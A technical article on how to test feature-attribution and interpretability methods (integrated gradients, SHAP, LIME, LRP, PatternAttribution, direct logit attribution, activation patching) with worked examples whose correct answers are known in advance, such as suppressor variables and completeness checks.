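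DeConvNet and Guided BackProp differ from the plain gradient only in how they treat rectifiers, the units that replace negative values with zero. A linear model has no rectifiers, so both methods return the gradient, which consists of the model's weights. LRP passes the output back through the network, giving each unit a share proportional to its contribution. On a linear model, its basic form returns each weight times its input.

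That leaves the premise about the correct explanation, which is the contested one.

### A signal and a distractor

Suppose that two sensors feed a model. The first picks up a quantity $y$ plus a disturbance $\varepsilon$, and the second picks up only the disturbance. In Kindermans and colleagues' terms, the signal has direction (1, 0) and the distractor has direction (1, 1):

$$x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} y + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\varepsilon$$

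The weights (1, −1) recover $y$ exactly, because subtracting the second reading from the first removes the disturbance. If $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5.

Gradient times input multiplies each weight by its input and gives (2.5, −2), as does basic LRP. Kindermans and colleagues instead multiply the weights by the signal alone, which is (0.5, 0), and get (0.5, 0). The two attributions differ by (2, −2), the distractor's contribution. These values cancel in the model's sum, but a heatmap shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues say such contributions make LRP heatmaps look noisy. Both attributions add up to the output of 0.5, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

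The example also shows why weights are a poor guide to where the signal is. If the second sensor picked up the disturbance twice as strongly, the distractor direction would be (1, 2) and the weights would have to change to (1, −0.5), even though the signal would still be in the first sensor only.

Kindermans and colleagues address this by learning the signal direction from data. For a linear unit, they divide the covariance between each input and the output by the variance of the output. In the example, the first reading rises by 1 when $y$ rises by 1 and the second is unrelated to $y$, so the result is (1, 0). They built two methods for deep networks on this idea, PatternNet for displaying the signal and PatternAttribution for scoring it, and both handle the example correctly.

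A test of these methods needs a looser tolerance than rounding error alone would require, because $y$ and $\varepsilon$ are never perfectly uncorrelated in a finite sample. With 10,000 examples and a disturbance that varies as much as the signal, the second entry will typically be off by about 0.01.

### Filters and patterns

The distinction between filters and patterns comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call a linear model's weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel.

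In one example, two experimental conditions have mean readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel alone contains no information about the condition. The noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The noise in the two channels tends to have opposite signs, so adding twice the second channel to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 without changing the signal. This raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum.

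Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data turns the filter into a pattern. The pattern's second entry is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, so the pattern points along (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

Haufe and colleagues think the choice between the pattern and the filter depends on the purpose. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a brain function needs to know where the signal originates, and so needs the pattern. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs an accurate filter, even if nobody can interpret its weights.

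This complicates the claim that a linear model has a known correct explanation. If the two readings are instead independent and equally variable, the same weights (1, −1) and input (2.5, 2) give a pattern of (0.5, −0.5) and a signal attribution of (0.25, 0.25) instead of (0.5, 0). A tester who wants to require the signal attribution as the answer therefore has to specify the data as well as the model and the input.

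### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like the second sensor a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target, but it improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another input. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

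*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what many methods return for a linear classifier with one informative input and one suppressor. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor whenever its noise is correlated with that of the informative input. So does permutation importance, which shuffles an input across examples and measures the loss in accuracy. The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, as do M-plots and FIRM, which measure how the model's average output varies with the value of one input.

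These three methods all use the correlations in the data, but SHAP shows that this is not enough. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Its marginal version fills in the unrevealed inputs without regard to the revealed ones, while its conditional version fills in values that are likely given the revealed ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

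In the sensor example, suppose $y$ and $\varepsilon$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If only the first reading of 2.5 is known, the expected output is 1.25, because on average half of the reading is disturbance. If only the second reading is known, the expected output is 0. If both are known, it is 0.5. Averaging each sensor's contribution over the two orders gives (1.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.875 for the first sensor and (0 − 0.75)/2 = −0.375 for the second.

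| Method | First sensor | Second sensor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, marginal SHAP | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.875 | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| Signal attribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppressors also affect experiments on larger inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods did poorly on a linear benchmark containing them.

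### Explaining the model or the data

A defender of gradient times input can reply that an attribution should explain the model, and this model does use the second sensor. If that sensor failed and read 0, the output would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. The score of −2 correctly describes this change, which a score of 0 would hide.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* offers a counterargument using a very similar model. If the disturbance itself grew from 2 to 3, both readings would rise by 1 and the output would stay at 0.5. The output is statistically independent of the disturbance, so it is misleading to say that the model bases its decision on the disturbance. A hiring model may likewise have a weight on a protected attribute because that weight removes the attribute's influence from another input.

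Both sides are right about what they describe. The defender changes one number at the model's input, while the critics change something in the world that affects both numbers. Haufe and colleagues accept that users need different information. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, including suppressors. A doctor looking for signs of a disease needs to know which inputs are associated with it.

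For the doctor's purpose, they propose the statistical association property, under which an input may get a non-zero score only if it is associated with the target. They correctly describe this as necessary but not sufficient, since a method that returned zero for every input would satisfy it.

One can restate much of the disagreement as a choice of baseline. If the baseline is the distractor, (2, 2), multiplying the weights by the difference between input and baseline gives the signal attribution, (0.5, 0). Kindermans and colleagues make the same connection for deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, where choosing the reference point amounts to estimating the distractor. The weights alone don't determine that point, because the model's output is 0 at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and one needs the data to tell which of them matches the distractor in a given input.

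The dispute matters little for verifying code, because each method's definition determines the correct output, which is (2.5, −2) for gradient times input and roughly (0.5, 0) for PatternAttribution. Reading the −2 as evidence that the second sensor carries information about $y$ would overinterpret a correct output.

### Methods that coincide

Several methods with quite different definitions give the same scores on a linear model, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues showed in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). For $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, each method below gives input $i$ the score $w_i x_i$.

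| Method | Calculation for input $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | the derivative $w_i$, times $x_i$ |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | the average derivative between 0 and $x$, times $x_i$ |
| Occlusion | the output minus the output with $x_i$ set to 0 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs set to 0 | the change from adding $x_i$, averaged over all orders |
| Basic LRP | the output, times the fraction $w_i x_i / \sum_j w_j x_j$ |

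The reason is that a linear model's derivative is the same everywhere and an input's effect does not depend on the others. Averaging over a path or over orders therefore changes nothing. (Approximations of patching that use gradients become exact for the same reason.)

The agreement depends on using a baseline of zero and occluding one input at a time. With a baseline of (1, 1) in the sensor example, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give (1.5, −1), while gradient times input and basic LRP, which don't use a baseline, still give (2.5, −2). Occluding a larger patch gives a single score for all the inputs in it.

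LRP's attributions depend on how the implementation treats a constant term. Adding a constant of 1 to the model raises its output to 1.5. An implementation that assigns the constant its own share of the output still returns (2.5, −2) for the inputs, but one that spreads the whole output over the inputs returns (7.5, −6). At the input (2, 2), the original model's output is 0 and basic LRP divides by zero, whereas the other methods return (2, −2).

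Required answers this simple can be used to check published formulas as well as code. On a linear model, the definition of integrated gradients that Wilming and colleagues use gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline, but the result they print has the form $\tfrac{1}{2}w_i(x_i^2 - x_i'^2)$. For the sensor example with a zero baseline, the printed formula would give 3.125 and −2, which add up to 1.125 instead of the output, 0.5. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because the correct formula also gives the suppressor a non-zero score unless the suppressor equals its baseline value.

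Some of the agreement extends to deep networks. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all inputs by the same factor shrinks every unit by that factor, so no ReLU switches on or off as the inputs shrink toward zero. Samek and colleagues show that gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and basic LRP therefore still coincide. A tester can set a network's biases to zero and compare the three implementations on the whole network. Occlusion may give different results because removing one input can switch a ReLU on or off.

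### LIME on simple models

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. For images, it divides the picture into patches called superpixels. It makes many copies of the picture, each with about half the superpixels, chosen at random, replaced by a plain colour, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses each superpixel's coefficient as its score.

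Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived what this procedure returns for simple models. If the model is linear in the pixels, the score of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} w_u (x_u - r_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel and $r_u$ is the replacement value of pixel $u$. If the replacement is black, with $r_u = 0$, this is gradient times input added up over the superpixel. In five runs on a handwritten digit, LIME's scores matched the formula. One superpixel scored zero despite large weights because all its pixels were black.

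By default, however, LIME replaces each superpixel with its mean colour, which changes the correct score. Suppose a superpixel has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.6, both with a weight of 10. Replacing both pixels with black gives a score of 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8. Replacing them with their mean, 0.4, gives 10 × (−0.2) + 10 × 0.2 = 0, and the score would be 0 for any weight the two pixels shared.

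On a linear model, a tester can check LIME's scores up to rounding, even though LIME samples at random. The model's output on each altered copy of the image is exactly a constant plus the scores of the superpixels present, so a least-squares fit recovers those scores once the copies are varied enough. LIME's default fit penalizes large coefficients, which pulls the scores slightly towards zero, so the tester should switch the penalty off.

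A perfect fit stays perfect whatever weights the copies have, so code that computes the similarity weights wrongly will still pass the test. This is also why Garreau and Mardaoui's formula does not include the setting that controls those weights.

Their other simple model is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the shape spreads over $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when LIME weights all copies nearly equally. Two superpixels get 1/2 each, but four get only 1/8 each, for a total of 1/2. Shapley values would give each of the four 1/4. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape scores as much as one that contains most of it, since the detector outputs 0 without either. When LIME weights the copies less equally, the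 scores of a spread-out shape depend on the weights, so this case can test the code that handles the weights, which the linear model cannot test.

### Saturation, gating and interactions

Agreement on a linear model doesn't show how the methods behave in the situations the more elaborate ones were designed for. The methods give different attributions on the following small functions, with baselines of zero.

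| Function and input | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ at (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | (2.5, −2) | (2.5, −2) | (2.5, −2) |
| $\min(x, 1)$ at 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ at (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | (2.5, −2) | (0.5, −2) | (1.5, −1) |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Suppose that code for integrated gradients mistakenly evaluates every gradient at the input instead of along the path from the baseline. It will pass any test on a linear model, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. It will fail on $\min(x, 1)$ with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. The function is saturated at 3, so the gradient there is zero and the code returns an attribution of 0. The correct attribution is 1, because moving the input from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1.

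Garreau and Mardaoui measured how closely LIME and integrated gradients agree on trained image classifiers, as they do on linear models. They took the five superpixels each method scored highest and calculated the overlap as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and between 0.71 and 0.81 for three deeper networks. It fell to 0.35 for InceptionV3, a much larger network, for which random choice would give about 0.05. InceptionV3 also classified larger and more realistic photographs, so depth may not account for the whole drop.

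The function $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ adds a rectifier to the sensor model, so it outputs the difference only when the difference is positive. Removing the first reading makes the difference negative, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0 instead of to −2 as in the linear model. This change alone makes occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree.

Gating also limited Kindermans and colleagues' solution. The weights before a rectifier need to cancel the distractor only when the gate is open, so the signal and distractor can differ between the open and closed states. The researchers tested their estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier, by blanking out patches in order of their scores and measuring how fast the predicted class's probability fell. The version that learns a single signal direction per unit solves the sensor example, but it did worse here than basic LRP, which fails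 that example. Only a version with separate directions for open and closed gates did clearly better than both. Solving the linear case therefore did not guarantee success on a deep network. The blanking test is also biased, since Wilming and colleagues found that tests of this kind also treat suppressors as important.

Interactions between inputs raise a problem for the definition of a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent and centred on zero. The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. They treat $x_3$ as the suppressor and the other two as relevant. But neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with the label on its own, because knowing $s_1$ alone doesn't help predict the sign of the product. The statistical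 association property applies to one input at a time, so under it all three should score zero.

PatternLocal fits a local linear model, as LIME does, and then uses nearby training examples to convert the model's weights into a pattern. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, it gave $x_3$ almost no importance, while LIME, SHAP and the gradient gave it a substantial amount. But the proof that the score is exactly zero uses covariances from the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples scatter about equally in all directions and the pattern turns back into the weights, so the result requires a wide neighbourhood.

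Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which classifiers had to recognise block shapes against noise. They treated the pixels of the shapes as the correct answer. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated between pixels, two standard edge-detection filters did as well or better. The filters found the shapes by their sharp outlines, without using the classifier.

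## Attributions that must add up to the output

On a linear model, a tester can predict each attribution separately. Nobody can do this for a large trained network, but the definitions of several attribution methods fix the sum of the attributions for any model and input. A tester can therefore check the sum on every explanation from these methods without building a special model.

### Completeness, local accuracy and conservation

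Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property completeness. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attributions $A_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness lets people read attributions as amounts. This matters when they use the model's score as a number, as an insurer does when computing a premium from credit records. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a network predicted whether a molecule would act on a certain protein. Pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

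Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They call its version of the property local accuracy, which requires the attributions plus a base value to equal the model's output. The base value is the model's average output over many inputs, whereas completeness uses the output for a single baseline input.

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the property is conservation. Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the layer below, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. Conservation makes the check more informative because a tester can add up the relevance at each layer and see where the total first changes.

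Strict conservation holds only in networks without biases. Suppose a neuron receives a relevance of 10, and its activation consists of 6 from one input, 3 from another and 1 from its bias. It passes 6 and 3 back to the inputs, so the total drops to 9. The tester has to add the biases' shares back before comparing the layers.

These checks need only the attributions, the model's output on the input, and either its output on the baseline or its stored average, so they work without labels or a known mechanism. They apply only to methods that guarantee the sum. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee local accuracy, so a LIME explanation that fails to add up is not evidence of a bug.

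### When the input equals the baseline

If the input is the baseline, the difference in output is zero and the attributions must sum to zero. Completeness alone would allow attributions of 5 and −5. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, has a stricter required answer, which follows from its formula:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

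Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. When the input equals the baseline, every difference is zero, so every attribution must be exactly zero. The same is true of Shapley values that replace absent features with values from a single reference input, when the input equals that reference, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing. When SHAP averages over a varied background dataset, the attributions can be nonzero even if the input is one of the dataset's rows.

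Testing with the input equal to the baseline catches code that multiplies by $x_i$ instead of $x_i - x'_i$, but only if the baseline is not zero. If both are an all-black image, the faulty code also returns zeros. The test misses a wrong gradient whatever the baseline, because the formula multiplies the gradient by zero.

### A function that levels off

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input network to show why they integrate the gradient:

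$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU is the rectifier, so this is the function $\min(x, 1)$ from the previous section, which levels off at $x = 1$. The gradient at an input of 2 is again 0, although the output is 1 higher there than at the baseline of 0.

Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1.

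A computer usually approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a few points. With five steps and the gradient taken at the left end of each, the points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so the attribution is 1.2 and the check shows an error of 0.2. Samek and colleagues' pseudocode uses left ends, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues' formula uses right ends, which give an attribution of 0.8. Either way, the magnitude of the error is 0.2 with five steps, about 0.02 with 51 and about 0.002 with 501.

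All these step counts are odd. The bend lies halfway along the path, so with an even number of steps, half of the points fall on the slope and the left-hand sum is exactly right. This assumes that the software sets the gradient at the bend to 0, as is usual. Someone who tested this function with 50 steps would see no error and might think the approximation is better than it is. Moving the input to 3 puts the bend a third of the way along the path, so an even number of steps no longer guarantees an exact sum.

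Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5% for real networks. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the sum of the attributions and adding steps if it is off.

Adding steps also helps separate approximation error from bugs, because an error that doesn't shrink with more steps needs another explanation. The faulty code from the previous section, which evaluates every gradient at the input, returns 0 for $f(2)$ whether it uses five steps or 5,000.

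Errors in different features' attributions can also cancel, so a small error in the sum does not guarantee that each attribution is accurate. For $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ at (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but the five-step left-hand sum gives 1.2 and −1.2. Both are off by 0.2, yet they sum to zero as required.

### Checks built into Captum and SHAP

Captum is a library of attribution methods for PyTorch. Its *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives the default as 50 steps placed by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is more accurate than using left or right endpoints. On request, the function returns a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. The package's PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, shows deltas of a few ten-millionths and recommends more steps when they are large. The page describes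 the delta as approximation error, which is reasonable if the code has no bug.

In a PyTorch forum thread, *Integrated Gradients*, a user asked whether to discard samples with a high delta before analysing the rest. Rerunning them with more steps would be better, because discarding them would tend to remove the inputs on which the network is most nonlinear and so bias the results.

The SHAP library checks the sum by default in its explainer for tree models, which predict by sending an input down a series of yes-or-no splits. If the sum is too far off, the program stops with an error. According to SHAP's documentation, the check takes little time and can catch unforeseen errors. It currently runs only when the user explains the model's raw output.

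The documentation also warns that this raw output is not always what the model's prediction function returns. For a classifier built with the XGBoost library, the base value and the attributions add up to log-odds. If the base value is −1 and the attributions sum to 3, the log-odds are 2 and the predicted probability is about 0.88. A user who compares 2 with 0.88 may wrongly suspect a bug.

### Documented failures

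SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date the check to November 2019 and list repeated repairs since then. The last column of this table is an interpretation, because the notes describe each repair in only about a line.

| Release | Repair | Likely type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | loosened a tolerance that was too tight | rounding |
| October 2023 | fixed the check for PyTorch networks, which the same release introduced | bug in the check |
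| March 2025 | fixed another problem with tight tolerances | rounding |
| March 2025 | fixed a check failure due to an overflow of 32-bit integers | bug |
| March 2025 | corrected wrong attributions for missing data in tree models | bug in the explainer |
| May 2026 | fixed base values on graphics processors that had shifted the sums for models with several classes | bug in the explainer |

The notes do not describe how the developers discovered the wrong attributions for missing data, but a sum check can detect this kind of fault. The tree explainer works on its own copy of the model. Suppose the model sends a missing value to a leaf that predicts 10, but the copy sends it to a leaf that predicts 30. The attributions and base value then add up to 30, which is 20 more than the model's output.

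The two tolerance repairs show that a failed check can be a false alarm, but they cannot account for every failure. In *SHAP Exception* (2021), a user trained a tree model of weekly sales on 421,570 rows with 164 columns. For one row, the attributions summed to about 25.7 trillion, while the model's output was 106,205.58. Near 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are less than 0.01 apart, so ordinary rounding of the output cannot explain the difference.

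The user reshaped the input, trained a new model on 500 rows and reinstalled the library, but none of this worked, and the post gives no cause. The error message included the setting that turns the check off, for users who find the difference acceptable. Turning it off here would have been a serious mistake, because a bar chart scales to its longest bar, so attributions in the trillions could have looked ordinary.

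Some failures come from using a method on a model it does not support. SHAP's additive explainer assumes that inputs do not interact. According to its documentation, attributions for other models will be incorrect and will fail the check that they add up to the output. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ is 1 at (1, 1), but raising either input alone from a baseline of (0, 0) leaves it at 0, so the separate effects add up to 0 instead of 1.

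No one appears to have counted how often users switch the check off, but there are individual cases. In one GitHub issue, a developer blamed a failure on a bug in SHAP and turned the check off in one group of tests "for now", while noting that the attributions might then be inaccurate.

EconML, a library for estimating causal effects, turns the check off for its users. Its code identified SHAP's tree explainer by its class name, so when SHAP renamed the class in version 0.43, the setting stopped working and the check came back on. Reinhold (2024) submitted a fix in April that turned it off again. The next day, a user reported in EconML's *Issues* that the check failed reproducibly. The two may be connected. If so, the rename exposed a discrepancy that EconML's users would otherwise not have seen. Switching off the check does not show whether that discrepancy was harmless.

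### Direct logit attribution

The sum check also applies to components inside a transformer. Direct logit attribution splits a token's score, or logit, into contributions from the initial vector and from each attention layer and MLP. The final residual-stream vector is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of these layers, so one can apply the unembedding to each term separately.

The final normalization complicates this because it divides by the root mean square of the whole vector. The usual solution is to compute that number once, from the full vector, and divide every component's output by it. For a model with this type of normalization and no biases in the final step, the score of token $v$ is

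$$\text{score}_v = \sum_c \frac{w_v \cdot (g \odot c)}{r}$$

Here $c$ runs over the component outputs, $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, $g$ contains the gains, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $r$ is the root mean square of the full vector. In the following one-layer example, the gains are (2, 1), the token's row is (5, 10) and $r$ is 5.

| Component | Output | Contribution to the score |
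|---|---|---|
| Initial vector | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Attention | (2, 2) | 8 |
| MLP | (−2, 4) | 4 |
| Sum | (1, 7) | 16 |

The model's own score is also 16, so the check passes. If the code mistakenly normalized each output by its own root mean square, the contributions would be 20, 20 and about 6.3, and the check would fail because they add up to about 46.3. It would also fail if the code left out the initial vector, because the sum would be 12.

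Other models require extra terms. GPT-2's final normalization also adds a bias vector, which contributes a constant to each token's score. Researchers often split an attention part into its parallel heads, and any bias added after the heads needs its own term because it belongs to none of them. In Gemma-2, the contributions must add up to the score's value before the model squeezes it into a fixed range.

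The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so the sum has 97 terms even without a separate term for each head. Large positive and negative terms can cancel, so the rounding error may be large compared with the final score. As with the lens checks, repeating the sum in higher precision settles doubtful cases.

Even when contributions add up to the score, removing a component can change the score by an amount different from its contribution. If the attention output in the example were zero and the MLP output stayed the same, the final vector would be (−1, 5), with a root mean square of about 3.6. The score would fall from 16 to about 11.1, a drop of 4.9, although direct logit attribution assigns attention a contribution of 8. The two numbers differ because the method holds the divisor fixed, while removing the component changes it.

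### Equal shares

A useless method can also pass the sum check. For example, a method could take the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline, and divide it equally among the features. The shares add up to the difference for any model. The method also passes the check in which the input equals the baseline, because every share is then zero.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that $d$ features give $d$ unknown attributions but only one equation, so there are infinitely many solutions. Checking the sum can reveal that something is missing or counted twice, but not that an amount went to the wrong feature.

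For the model $3x_1 + x_2$, moving from a baseline of (1, 1) to (3, 2) raises the output from 4 to 11, and the correct attributions are 6 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

| Fault | Attributions | Sum | Difference in output used by the check | Check fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 1) | 7 | 7 | no |
| Baseline not subtracted from the input | (9, 2) | 11 | 7 | yes |
| Second feature lost | (6, 0) | 6 | 7 | yes |
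| Features in the wrong order | (1, 6) | 7 | 7 | no |
| Equal shares | (3.5, 3.5) | 7 | 7 | no |
| Baseline of (0, 0) used throughout | (9, 2) | 11 | 11 | no |

If an implementation uses the wrong baseline throughout, the check still passes because the sum of the attributions and the difference in output are both calculated from that baseline. A tester can avoid this by calculating the difference in output separately, using the baseline the user asked for.

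For some methods, the sum is correct by construction, so passing the check is no evidence that the estimates are good. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the model's output on many partly masked inputs. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the required sum to eliminate one unknown, so that the program calculates the last attribution by subtracting the others from the total. If the correct values are 2, 3 and 5 but poor sampling gives 4 for the first, the last becomes 3 and the total is still 10.

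TreeSHAP, the algorithm in SHAP's tree explainer, can misallocate attribution among features in real models. A user reported on GitHub that it gave unequal attributions to two features that played identical roles in the model and the data. To see how this happens, suppose that two yes-or-no features usually agree. Of 1,000 training examples, 400 have neither feature, 400 have both, 100 have only the first, and 100 have only the second. The model predicts 0 with neither, 50 with one, and 100 with both.

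In the version of the method that needs no background dataset, the explainer handles an unknown feature by following both branches of the tree, weighted by the number of training examples in each. For an example with both features, a tree that splits on feature 1 first behaves as follows:

| Known features | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| feature 1 | 90 |
| feature 2 | 75 |
| both | 100 |

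Averaging over the two orders gives feature 1 (40 + 25)/2 = 32.5 and feature 2 (25 + 10)/2 = 17.5. A tree that makes identical predictions but splits on feature 2 first gives the same two values in reverse. By symmetry, each feature should get 25. All three pairs add up to 50, so they all pass the sum check.

Defenders of completeness can reply that nobody proposed it as a sufficient test. Wang and colleagues describe such axioms as necessary and desirable but possibly not sufficient for a useful explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists completeness alongside several other axioms, and together they may leave only one possible method. One of the others, the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any feature that has no effect on the model.

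Equal shares satisfy all of these axioms except the dummy axiom. Features with identical roles get identical attributions. When only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero score. The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the attributions for each, and attributions do not depend on how the model is coded. Testers can check the dummy axiom separately by adding an input that the model ignores and requiring its attribution to be zero.

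Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness and the dummy axiom, but they can give different attributions. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values assign one half to each feature, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

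## Patches and circuits whose effect is known in advance

Lenses and attributions only read values from a model's run. Patching overwrites an activation partway through the run, so patching code can also write to the wrong place or write nothing. A tester can work out the effect of some patches in advance. The same is true of some circuits, because researchers test a circuit by patching everything outside it.

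### Self-patches and full patches

In a self-patch, the tester records an activation, repeats the run and writes the recorded value back where it came from. The output must not change, because every later step receives the same numbers as before.

A full patch replaces the first run's residual stream at one layer with the second run's, at every token position. The output must then equal the second run's output, because the later layers receive the text only through these vectors. Both texts need the same number of tokens and the same padding, since many models supply position information to the later layers separately.

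Patching code usually relies on hooks, which are functions that run when the model reaches a chosen layer. A small example shows which bugs the two checks expose. The model has two layers and one number per position, and the text has two tokens. Layer 2 adds to each number the average of all numbers up to and including that position. In the first run, the numbers entering layer 2 are 2 and 4, so the output at the last position is 4 + 3 = 7. In the second run, they are 6 and 10, so the output is 10 + 8 = 18. The patch goes in just before layer 2.

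| Fault | Self-patch (must give 7) | Full patch (must give 18) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 18 |
| Hook never runs | 7 | 7 |
| Only the last position patched | 7 | 16 |
| Last value written one position early | 8 | 11 |
| Layer 2 overwrites the recorded values | 12.5 | 33 |
| Patch goes in after layer 2 | 7 | 18 |

The overwriting fault occurs when the code stores a reference to the model's memory instead of a copy, and the next layer updates that memory in place. Another caching bug gives 16 on the full patch. When generating text, models save attention values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a patched run reuses the values saved from the first run, the patch has no effect at those positions.

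A self-patch test passes even if the hook never runs, so it isn't enough on its own. A full patch detects that bug but can't detect a patch at the wrong layer, because it produces the second run's output at every layer. Patching only the first position gives different results at different layers. Before layer 2, the patch makes the last position 4 + (6 + 4)/2 = 9, but after layer 2 the last position stays at 7. Likewise, in a real language model, patching every position except the last after the final layer must leave the next-token scores unchanged, because no attention step remains to carry the change to the last position.

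Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so prompts that begin the same way provide another exact check. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" share their first three tokens, so both runs have the same activations at those positions, and patching them from one run into the other must have no effect. This check will usually fail if the code pads one prompt on the left without shifting the positions to match.

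### Splicing in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers often want to patch the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of whole activations. They first replace the activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ plus an error term:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

If a patch replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction plus the error term, and no feature is changed, the model's output must stay the same up to rounding. This check fails if the error term comes from an earlier prompt, or if the code reads the activation at one point and writes it back at another. It can also reveal scaling mistakes. Suppose the code divides $x = (3, 4)$ by its length, 5, and the SAE reconstructs the result, (0.6, 0.8), as (0.5, 0.8). The error is (0.1, 0). If the code scales only the reconstruction back up, the sum is (2.6, 4) instead of (3, 4), and the check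 fails.

The check can't test the SAE itself, because the error term absorbs whatever the SAE gets wrong. An SAE with random weights passes, and so does one trained on a different layer.

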